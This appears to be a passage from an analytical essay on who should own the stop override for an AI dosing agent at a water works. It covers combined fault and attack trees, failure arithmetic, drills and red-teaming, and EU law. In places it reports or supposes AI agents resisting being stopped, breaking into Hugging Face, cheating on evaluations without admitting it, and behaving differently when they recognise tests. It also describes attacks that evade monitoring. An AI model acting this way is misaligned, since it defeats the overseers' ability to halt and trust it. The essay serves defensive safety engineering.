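*Leveraging Existing PHA Studies to Assess Cybersecurity Risk* argues that security studies done separately from hazard studies often recommend more protection than is needed, because the people doing them don't know which accidents an attack could cause. The International Society of Automation (ISA) has published a similar procedure that takes the worst consequences from the existing hazard study.

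A review that starts from a hazard study also misses whatever that study left out. It treats manual work on equipment with no computer connection as unhackable, so it would leave out a bribed employee who turns a valve by hand. It also covers whether an attacker could hide an alarm, but not whether a tired operator would respond to one.

### Faults and attacks in one tree

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event at the top and breaks it down into causes. An "and" gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an "or" gate means that one is enough. An attack tree does the same for the steps of an attack. A combined tree can show how the water works might lose both ways of stopping its agent:

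- The button fails because a contact has corroded, a technician has left it disconnected or an insider has cut the wire.
- Remote withdrawal fails because the login server has crashed or junk traffic has blocked it.

Three causes can disable the button and two can disable remote withdrawal, so six pairs of causes can disable both. Engineers call these pairs minimal cut sets because both causes in a pair must occur for the two controls to fail. Two pairs are entirely accidental, one is entirely hostile, and three combine an accident with an attack. Those three would not appear in a fault tree limited to accidents or an attack tree limited to attacks. If the button also depended on the login server, either a crash or junk traffic would be enough to disable both controls.

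*Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Diale and colleagues, 2025) found a mixed cut set in a service that sends commands to satellites. It combined a password, a username and a human error, and multi-factor authentication would block it. Another defence covered both a software bug and an attack. Several causes, including malware and human error on its own, had no defence.

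Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Querying Fault and Attack Trees*, extended a fault tree for a water network by replacing a single box labelled "threat" with an attack tree. In it, the attacker steals credentials, gets in through a malicious email or an infected USB stick, and changes the chemicals in the water. They also designed a language for asking what-if questions about the tree, which suits attacks well because nobody knows how likely an attack is to succeed. One example is whether the risk of contaminated water stays below 8% both when the USB attack has a 12% chance of success and when it has a 34% chance.

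In a combined tree, the way probabilities are combined depends on whether the events are faults or attacks. Suppose there are two ways to defeat the button, with chances of 0.02 and 0.03. If they are independent faults, the chance that at least one happens is 0.02 + 0.03 − 0.0006, or about 0.049. If they are attacks, the usual method takes the larger figure, 0.03, because it assumes the attacker tries only the best route. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 14 joint methods, points out this difference.

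They also note that these trees assume the lowest-level causes are independent. That assumption fails if an attacker waits for the technician to disconnect the button, or if every safeguard gradually weakens, as FRAM describes. Kolb and colleagues conclude that researchers still poorly understand how safety and security interact, and that the methods mostly merge older ones. Their test case is a door that must open in a fire but keep out burglars. Some of the trees can't represent that conflict without an extra type of gate, and no one could have used any of them to decide which side of the Germanwings cockpit door to trust.

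### Whether joint methods find more

There is little evidence on whether joint methods find more than separate ones. *A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method* notes that only a few empirical studies have compared joint methods. One is *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018), which tried three joint methods on the same boat. STPA with STPA-Sec was potentially slower than a method that goes through the boat's components one by one. Proponents of STPA had reported that it took less time than traditional safety analysis and found the same accidents and more.

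In later work on the boat, analysts derived a data-flow diagram from the STPA control structure and found five more security threats, most of them involving unencrypted data. STPA alone had missed these, although it is supposed to cover the whole system, so a team that adopts STPA should keep the security team's data-flow diagram.

When researchers ran a hazard analysis and a threat analysis on the same model of a small internet-connected system, the two lists of harms largely overlapped. This is some evidence against the idea that each discipline's method leaves different gaps. But most of the grid's gaps concern causes, and two teams can agree that an overdose is the harm to prevent and still list different causes.

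### The full calculation

The safety team's first estimate of the stop's chance of failure on demand was 0.0088, and allowing for bypasses raised it to 0.058. Neither figure included attackers. Suppose that 90% of demands come from ordinary malfunctions, 7% from outsiders and 3% from an AI trying to avoid being stopped, and that the stop fails half the time in the last two cases. The total is

0.90 × 0.058 + 0.07 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10.

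That is nearly twelve times the first estimate, and almost half the failures come from the one in ten demands that are hostile. With one demand every two years, the mechanism would fail about once every 20 years, while the town's target is once every 200 years.

All these inputs are invented, so the team should vary them.

| Change to the inputs | Chance of failure on demand | Share of failures from hostile demands |
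|---|---|---|
| None | 0.102 | 49% |
| Hostile demands are 1% of the total | 0.062 | 8% |
| Hostile demands are 20% of the total | 0.146 | 68% |
| The stop fails in 10% of hostile demands | 0.062 | 16% |
| The stop fails in 90% of hostile demands | 0.142 | 63% |
| Nobody bypasses the stop | 0.058 | 86% |

The stop misses its target of 0.01 by a wide margin in every row, so that conclusion doesn't depend much on the guesses. But the hostile share ranges from 8% to 86% depending on the guesses, so "almost half" is too uncertain to quote as a finding.

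A more basic objection is that hostile acts have no stable frequency, so the total is not a forecast. Engineers can estimate how often contacts corrode because they have seen many contacts in similar conditions. For AI, Carlucci and colleagues put the historical rate of catastrophic loss of control at zero, and they know of no established way to break such an event into steps with probabilities. If the stop becomes harder to defeat, some attackers will also give up and others will look for another way in, which changes both the 7% and the 0.5.

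It is still useful for comparing repairs. With the original inputs, ending the bypasses would help as much as cutting the failure rate in hostile demands from 50% to about 6%. The plant could probably end the bypasses sooner, and doing so would help even if no one ever attacked.

The 0.10 also leaves out the chance that the operator fails to act. If there is a 0.3 chance that nobody acts in time, the chance of a missed stop rises to about 0.37, which means one missed stop every five or six years. A dose limiter would then prevent most of the overdoses, but its effectiveness depends heavily on whether it is software or mechanical. Suppose both kinds fail in 0.88% of ordinary demands, independently of the stop. If the software limiter also fails in half of hostile demands, the town can expect an unchecked overdose about once in 57 years, compared with about once in 600 years for a mechanical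 limiter that fails no more often under attack. The 57-year figure is optimistic, because an intruder who has defeated the stop has probably already done much of what is needed to defeat the software limiter.

### What a pass proves

Tests can replace some of these guesses with measurements. Suppose a stop fails with probability *p* each time, independently. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

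(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty passes therefore support a failure rate of at most 10%, and the same rule gives the 300 trials needed to support 1%. If one of the 300 tests fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%. If the engineers then change the design, they have to start counting again.

A pass in the yearly function test proves only that the equipment worked at that moment under those conditions. Pressing a button 300 times in an afternoon doesn't provide 300 independent trials, because a contact that works once will almost certainly work a minute later. Testing once at each of 300 similar plants would give much better evidence about corrosion. But if the plants all run the same software, they could all pass and still share a bug that appears only when the server is overloaded.

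If all twelve operators in a user study stop a simulated overdose, the 95% upper confidence bound on their failure rate is still about 22%. The operators also know they are being studied, so their success doesn't show that they will be alert on an ordinary night.

In an **unannounced drill**, a supervisor feeds a false chlorine reading to the control room while a colleague watches the real one. The supervisor times everything from the first alarm to the halt, including delays that other tests leave out, such as an operator phoning a manager for permission. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI requires responders to pause a flagged agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A drill at four in the morning would show whether they follow that rule. A waterworks that copied it would also have to check that treated water takes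 more than 30 minutes to reach the nearest tap.

Drills are too rare to show that the failure rate is low, but they can easily reveal a high one. If operators miss half of all drills, the chance that they miss at least one of four is 94%. After each drill, the supervisor should tell the operators that the reading was false, to limit the loss of trust that Bainbridge warned of.

In a **manual-operation exercise**, the operators stop the agent and run the plant themselves for a shift or longer, while the team times the switch to manual dosing. The exercise should also remove any summaries and alarm rankings that the agent produces, since the operators would lose those in a real stop. An experienced crew's success on a calm day is weak evidence that a crew with two new employees could manage in a storm, so each crew should take a turn, and some exercises should simulate bad conditions.

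### Adversaries that adapt

In an adversarial test, skilled people try to defeat the stop. Axios reports that the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched. Such findings are valuable because they prove that a way around the safeguard exists. If the testers find none, other people, or the same people with more time or access, might still find one.

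The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to an attacker, because it assumes that future demands will resemble the tests. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. A team that happened to choose one of those eight and repeat it 300 times might well have caught it every time and claimed a miss rate below 1%. A real attacker would look for one of the 20 attacks that the monitoring never caught.

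Attackers can also keep trying. As Doshi and colleagues note, a persistent attacker may need only one success and can tailor attempts to the defence. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 attempts will succeed. A stop that only just meets the town's target is therefore very likely to fail against someone who can try that many times without being noticed. Detecting failed attempts and locking out their source may help more than reducing the 1% chance.

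Replaying a past attack is even weaker evidence. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but the company built that monitoring after learning what the agents had done.

An AI that behaves differently under test also undermines the rule. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and always allows the stop in those. Only about 30 of 300 passes are then evidence of how it behaves at work, so the bound rises from 1% to 10%. If it recognises every test, none of the passes are evidence. The team can't correct for this, because it doesn't know what share of tests the agent recognises. Software updates cause a similar problem even if the agent behaves the same under test. Carlucci and colleagues warn that the safeguards may still be calibrated to the old model, so earlier passes may no longer count.

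The water works can avoid part of this problem by taking the agent out of the test. Engineers can connect a program in its place that sends the worst commands they can think of, from an account with the agent's permissions, and check that the stop still works. The result then doesn't depend on whether the agent would have cooperated, but the test covers only the commands the engineers thought of and leaves out the agent's influence on the operator.

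## Deciding who owns the override

Suppose the operators at the water works miss two of four drills. The owner of the override has to decide whether to redesign the prompt, add a second operator or fit a smaller dosing pump, and the three teams will probably disagree. If owners mostly see the failures that their own methods are designed to find, the choice of owner also affects which failures get fixed.

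### What practitioners report

Safety and security staff start from different assumptions. Control Design's *Safety vs. security* (2024) explains that a safety analysis weighs the severity and likelihood of harm, while security assumes a breach will happen. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adds that threat modelling aims to protect a system from its surroundings, while safety frameworks examine the harm the system itself does. A safety owner at the water works would probably start with the town's water, and a security owner with the agent's accounts.

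The same paper argues that where harm is the main concern, a safety analysis can often contain the threat model, because a threat is a type of hazard. That is a fair argument for giving the safety team the override, but the team also needs the skill to analyse threats. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) says it is hard to expect a deep security analysis from safety engineers, who aren't security experts.

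The two groups also seem to meet less than they should. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) surveyed 95 safety practitioners about working with security staff. They agreed that the two groups rarely interact when setting requirements or checking a finished system, and that this harms safety work. They also agreed that safety depends on security, but disagreed on whether security depends on safety. This fits the idea that each team's threat model has its own gaps, but the survey covered only one side's opinions and didn't compare threat models.

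Jamil, ben Othmane and Valani (2021) interviewed eleven experts about how they identify threats to computer-controlled physical systems. All eleven worked in security, so the study can't show whether safety engineers would identify different threats to the same system.

Staffing could explain some of the gaps. According to *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019), safety teams are often large and well established, while security teams are small and may not be able to attend as many meetings. A threat model may leave out an attack because the only security engineer was busy with another project.

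Putting the security team in charge of the override could cause a different problem at a water works, where staff might disconnect the stop button even if the team has listed the likely attackers well. Evripidou and Watson, who study staff in sectors such as water and energy, write that security often clashes with employees' values and gets in the way of their main tasks, so employees work around it. Control's *Network security and engineering are still not on the same page* shows the same friction over water treatment. An engineer argues that defenders need to understand the treatment process as well as the adversary, and a security chief replies that the two sides risk talking past each other.

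### Three standards for one car

The car industry divides dangers by cause, with a separate standard for each. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise without a malfunction, because the system has reached the limits of what it can do or somebody has misused it in a foreseeable way. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. The table applies all three to a system that steers and brakes until the driver takes over.

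| Standard | Cause | How the driver's override could fail |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunction | A broken pedal sensor doesn't register that the driver has braked |
| ISO 21448 | Limits of the function, foreseeable misuse | The driver trusts the system too much and looks up too late |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attack | An intruder sends forged messages that cancel the driver's braking |

A fatal crash in 2016 illustrates why it wasn't enough to consider only malfunctions, since a camera can miss an obstacle without being broken. According to Perez, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras didn't distinguish from a bright sky.

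ISO published its standard on malfunctions in 2011 and the other two about a decade later. This order suggests that engineers began with the causes they already knew how to analyse, which supports the claim that methods shape threat models. But cars in 2011 also had less automation and fewer network connections, so the other two causes were less pressing.

A manufacturer that follows all three standards has to consider every cause in the table, whichever team is in charge. The remaining gaps are where the standards overlap. For example, some drivers hang a weight on the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands. This is both foreseeable misuse and a deliberate attempt to defeat a protection. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) notes that it can be hard to decide whether a misuse of AI is a safety or a security failure. The safety and security teams could therefore each leave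 the problem to the other, and it would go unaddressed.

Unstated assumptions cause similar gaps. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) warns that safety cases, the written arguments that a system is safe, often assume without evidence that two channels are independent or that certain attacks won't occur. At the water works, the safety team might assume that the stop button and the remote withdrawal of credentials fail independently. The security team, unaware of that assumption, could then put both behind one login server.

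### Ownership or circumstances

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept studying AI systems that misbehave on their own, so the security label did not narrow its attention to outside attackers. Perez cites a July 2026 study by the institute, which found that every frontier model tested tried to cheat in evaluations and that none reliably acknowledged it.

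The renaming is a weak test. The government announced the name and the new priorities together, so we can't say that the name caused the priorities. The renaming also didn't create a new institute or change who owned it.

Accidents can also broaden a team's threat model. Axios reports that OpenAI overhauled its emergency response after its agents broke into Hugging Face. An AI monitor now reads the agents' reasoning and alerts the security team to apparent danger. Security staff are responding to a threat from the company's own AI, more because of the accident than because of their training. The attacks of 11 September 2001 similarly broadened the threat model in aviation, an industry with a strong safety tradition, and led to the reinforced cockpit door.

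The threats a company already worries about may also influence which team it chooses to own the override. A company that fears hackers may give the override to its security team for that reason. Its threat model will then list many attacks by hackers, but it might have listed them whichever team owned the override.

A better test would compare the threat models from before and after ownership of an override passed from one team to another, with the law, industry and staff numbers unchanged and no recent accident. None of the studies above did this.

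### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 15 covers cybersecurity. A company that gives each article to a different team could easily end up with a stop button that nobody has protected from attack.

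Perez points out that one of the Act's recitals also calls for built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". This is the closest the oversight provisions come to treating the AI as an adversary, but recitals guide how courts read a law and don't impose duties.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. The listed uses include critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes, so the earlier date would probably apply to the water works. Systems in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which matters if the town runs the plant itself.

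The vendor's description of the agent may affect whether Article 14 applies at all. The article covers high-risk AI systems, and one way for a system to count as high-risk is to be a safety component. A recital to the European Union's amendment states that an AI system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems intended only for automation or better performance don't have a safety function. A vendor that sells the dosing agent as a way to save chemicals could therefore argue that it isn't a safety component, even though a wrong dose could poison people. The town should write the stop requirements into the purchase contract so that it doesn't have to win that argument.

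If the Act applies, it divides the power to stop the system among four parties, according to Perez. The human overseer may interrupt it. The deployer, here the water works, must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. The provider may have to disable or recall it, and a public authority may step in if they fail to act. The Act specifies who must notify whom, but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

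These duties can also pass to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it, because that company becomes the legal provider. The original developer may still run the model, but the Act then requires it only to cooperate with the new provider and give it information and reasonable technical access, mainly for proving compliance. If the town rebrands the agent, it could take on a duty to disable a model that runs on somebody else's computers.

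The European Union's Machinery Regulation is a better template for a threat model. In a single list, it makes the manufacturer responsible for hardware faults, errors in the control logic, foreseeable human errors and malicious third parties. It also tells designers to avoid monitoring tasks that require long concentration. Machines must record both legitimate and illegitimate changes to their software, which would help an investigator distinguish a careless technician from an intruder. When several machines work together, the stop controls must also stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running, so a control that halted the agent but left the pumps overdosing would not comply.

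A safety team that follows the regulation, like one that follows the newer safety standards, will fill in the rows for attackers and tired operators, but it could still write only "use strong passwords" for attackers.

The 2026 amendment will also provide something close to the test described above. It removes machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to a paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly, the Machinery Regulation will reflect those requirements instead. The European Commission must add them through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. If the new text details how a stop should withstand faults but barely covers automation bias, that would be evidence that moving a requirement into safety law changes its content. The evidence would be limited because the Commission can't simply drop the AI Act's requirements.

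A similar comparison may be possible for other products. The Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows some of its requirements, including Article 14, to be limited where product law gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

### Stops in other laws

Seven of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed have binding stop requirements: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU law, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The other four mainly target a service or its use.

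Each law's purpose affects what it stops. China's 2023 rules, designed to control information, require providers to stop generating and transmitting illegal content. California's law is about labelling AI-generated material, so it requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to add the label. Neither law would help an operator facing an overdose. This is similar to the claim about teams, although here the lawmakers' purpose probably determined both what the rules require and which regulator was chosen.

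Companies' own policies have the same gap. Perez finds that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model, but not for halting one already running.

### What was missing when nothing stopped the AI

Perez's study of AI incidents is the best evidence on what an override's owner is likely to lack. It uses the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Perez used 80 incidents to develop the questions, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately code the other 1,400 for whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped it, and what could have stopped it. Perez resolved disagreements by rules fixed in advance, but personally decided those that involved physical harm or AI agents.

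AI was central in 1,213 incidents, and nothing stopped the system in 972 (80%) of them. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. The rest came from companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers.

Nobody used a stop in 972 incidents, although one was available in 340 of them. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but somebody would first have had to supply either the authority or the technology. The table shows which was missing.

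| Type of incident | Authority missing | Technical capacity missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| AI agents, any harm | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The last row overlaps with the others. Based on these figures, a company worried about a biased scoring tool should first decide who has the authority to turn it off, while a water utility should first check that its stop command can reach the pumps.

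The coding is less certain than the counts suggest. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but on what could have stopped it in only about 60%. Perez chose 24 difficult or important cases on which the models had agreed, rechecked them, and changed five. There is no agreement figure for the choice between authority and technology. Perez classified harms from deepfakes and similar content as lacking authority, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a legal duty to act. A reader who thinks the real obstacle is reliable detection of such content would classify many of these cases as lacking technology instead.

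The row on AI agents is even weaker evidence about a dosing agent, because only six of the 30 cases that lacked technical capacity involved software agents. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Perez hadn't planned the breakdown by harm and autonomy in advance, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a tested result.

Even so, the 340 unused stops and the 506 cases of missing authority point to problems that better equipment alone can't solve. An owner controls only part of the override if they can redesign the button but can't authorize operators to press it.

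### Four ways to assign ownership

The water works could let one team own the override alone, let one team own it but allow the other two to veto its decisions, set up a joint board, or divide the stop path among the teams.

A small calculation shows how the first three differ. Suppose a proposed design has a flaw that the security team has an 80% chance of noticing, and the safety and usability teams a 10% chance each. Each team also wrongly objects to 10% of sound designs, and the teams judge independently.

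| Arrangement | Chance of rejecting the flawed design | Chance of rejecting a sound design |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team alone | 10% | 10% |
| Safety team, with vetoes for the other two | 84% | 27% |
| Joint board, by majority vote | 15% | 3% |

The inputs are invented, but the board's poor result has a general cause. A majority vote requires a second team to see the problem, which is unlikely if only specialists can recognise it. Discussion before the vote would help, since the security engineer could explain the flaw to the other teams.

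**A single owner** decides quickly, and everyone knows who is responsible. This arrangement fails when the danger lies outside the owner's expertise. Asking another team to add its analysis afterwards only partly helps. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* describes this approach as "passing the ball" from safety to security engineers. If the safety assessment omits a login server, the security team may not examine it either.

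**Vetoes** catch more specialist flaws but also block more sound designs. They can also prolong a danger. If the usability team wants to remove a login from the stop button and the security team vetoes the change, the login stays in place while the teams argue. The plant should therefore restrict the agent during a dispute, which also gives both teams a reason to settle quickly. For example, it could let the agent propose doses but not set them.

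**A joint board** combines every team's knowledge, if everyone attends. A small security team may miss the meeting where the board decides. Members can also avoid responsibility more easily, because each can say that the others agreed. Manheim and Homewood cite research on company directors which found that a board can't do all the work of control, monitoring and oversight. A board that meets monthly could review the override, but it couldn't manage a bypass that happens between meetings.

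**Dividing the stop path** gives each part to the people who understand it. The safety team might own the pumps, the security team the network and the usability team the screen. This fails where the parts meet. The button can send its signal and the network can deliver it, but the pumps may not respond because each team tested only its own part.

Some division of control is unavoidable with an AI agent. Perez lists six places where somebody could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. The deployer usually controls the connections to tools, the model's provider controls the model and its servers, and other companies may control the rest. A halt in one place can leave work running in another. One team therefore needs to be responsible for whether the override works, even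 if it doesn't control every part, and to test the whole path from the operator's decision to the pumps.

### An allocation for the water works

The safety team should own the water works' override, and the security and usability teams should each have a veto. The worst outcome is physical harm to the town, and preventing it depends on knowing how the plant behaves when the agent stops. A company whose agent handles only customer records might reasonably choose its security team instead, since its worst outcome is probably a leak. A small plant without security or usability staff could hire outside reviewers and give them the same vetoes.

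| Decision | Who makes it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | The safety team | The other teams have ten working days to veto a change and must describe a specific failure it would cause; the plant manager settles disputes |
| Stopping the agent | Any operator in the control room, or the on-call engineer remotely | The laboratory technician can pause it for thirty minutes; no manager can forbid a stop |
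| Bypassing the stop | The shift supervisor, on site, at a technician's request | Four hours at a time and eleven hours a year while the agent controls the pumps; no limit while it can only read sensors |
| Restarting the agent | Two operators together | They follow written conditions; one operator may restart it within a narrow dose range if manual dosing can't continue |
| Accepting the remaining risk | The head of the safety team | The town council sets the maximum risk and must approve anything above it |

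The security team's diagram let the manager tell operators to keep the agent running, which left open whether the manager could forbid a stop. Under the ban on forbidding a stop, the manager cannot. A manager who disagrees with a stop can ask for a restart, which requires two operators and must meet the written conditions.

The person who bypasses the stop shouldn't be the one who wants the work finished. A technician therefore has to ask the supervisor to approve a bypass, and the safety team reviews the total bypass hours each month. If the supervisor keeps approving bypasses for the same job, the team should change the equipment or the procedure.

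The last row separates daily use of the override from responsibility for its risk, much as Manheim and Homewood separate control from oversight. An operator facing an overdose shouldn't have to consider how much risk the town has accepted, and the council shouldn't have to decide whether to stop a pump. Manheim and Homewood add that people need to understand a system to oversee it properly. The council should therefore see the expected number of years between overdoses and the main assumptions behind that estimate, not just a safety integrity level.

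Suppose the council accepts one unchecked overdose every 200 years. With the invented figures for hostile demands and inattentive operators, the plant could expect one about every 57 years with a software dose limiter and one about every 600 years with a mechanical limiter. The head of the safety team could accept the mechanical limiter but would have to take the software one to the council. Since the inputs are guesses, the council should also ask how far off they could be before the mechanical limiter missed the target. If overdoses were three times as frequent as estimated, the mechanical limiter would only just meet the target.

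The purchase contract should also require the vendor to announce model updates in advance, so that the safety team can repeat its tests, and to provide a contact who can halt the model at any hour. It should cover what happens if the vendor withdraws the model, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026. The vendor can cause a false stop that no one at the plant can reverse, so the operators need to be able to dose by hand for as long as it lasts.

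Once a year, someone from the security or usability team should fill in the grid of causes and results without seeing the safety team's version. The plant can then compare the two. Entries missing from the safety team's grid are likely gaps in its analysis. If the same rows have gaps every year, the plant should consider choosing a different owner or giving the safety team better help.
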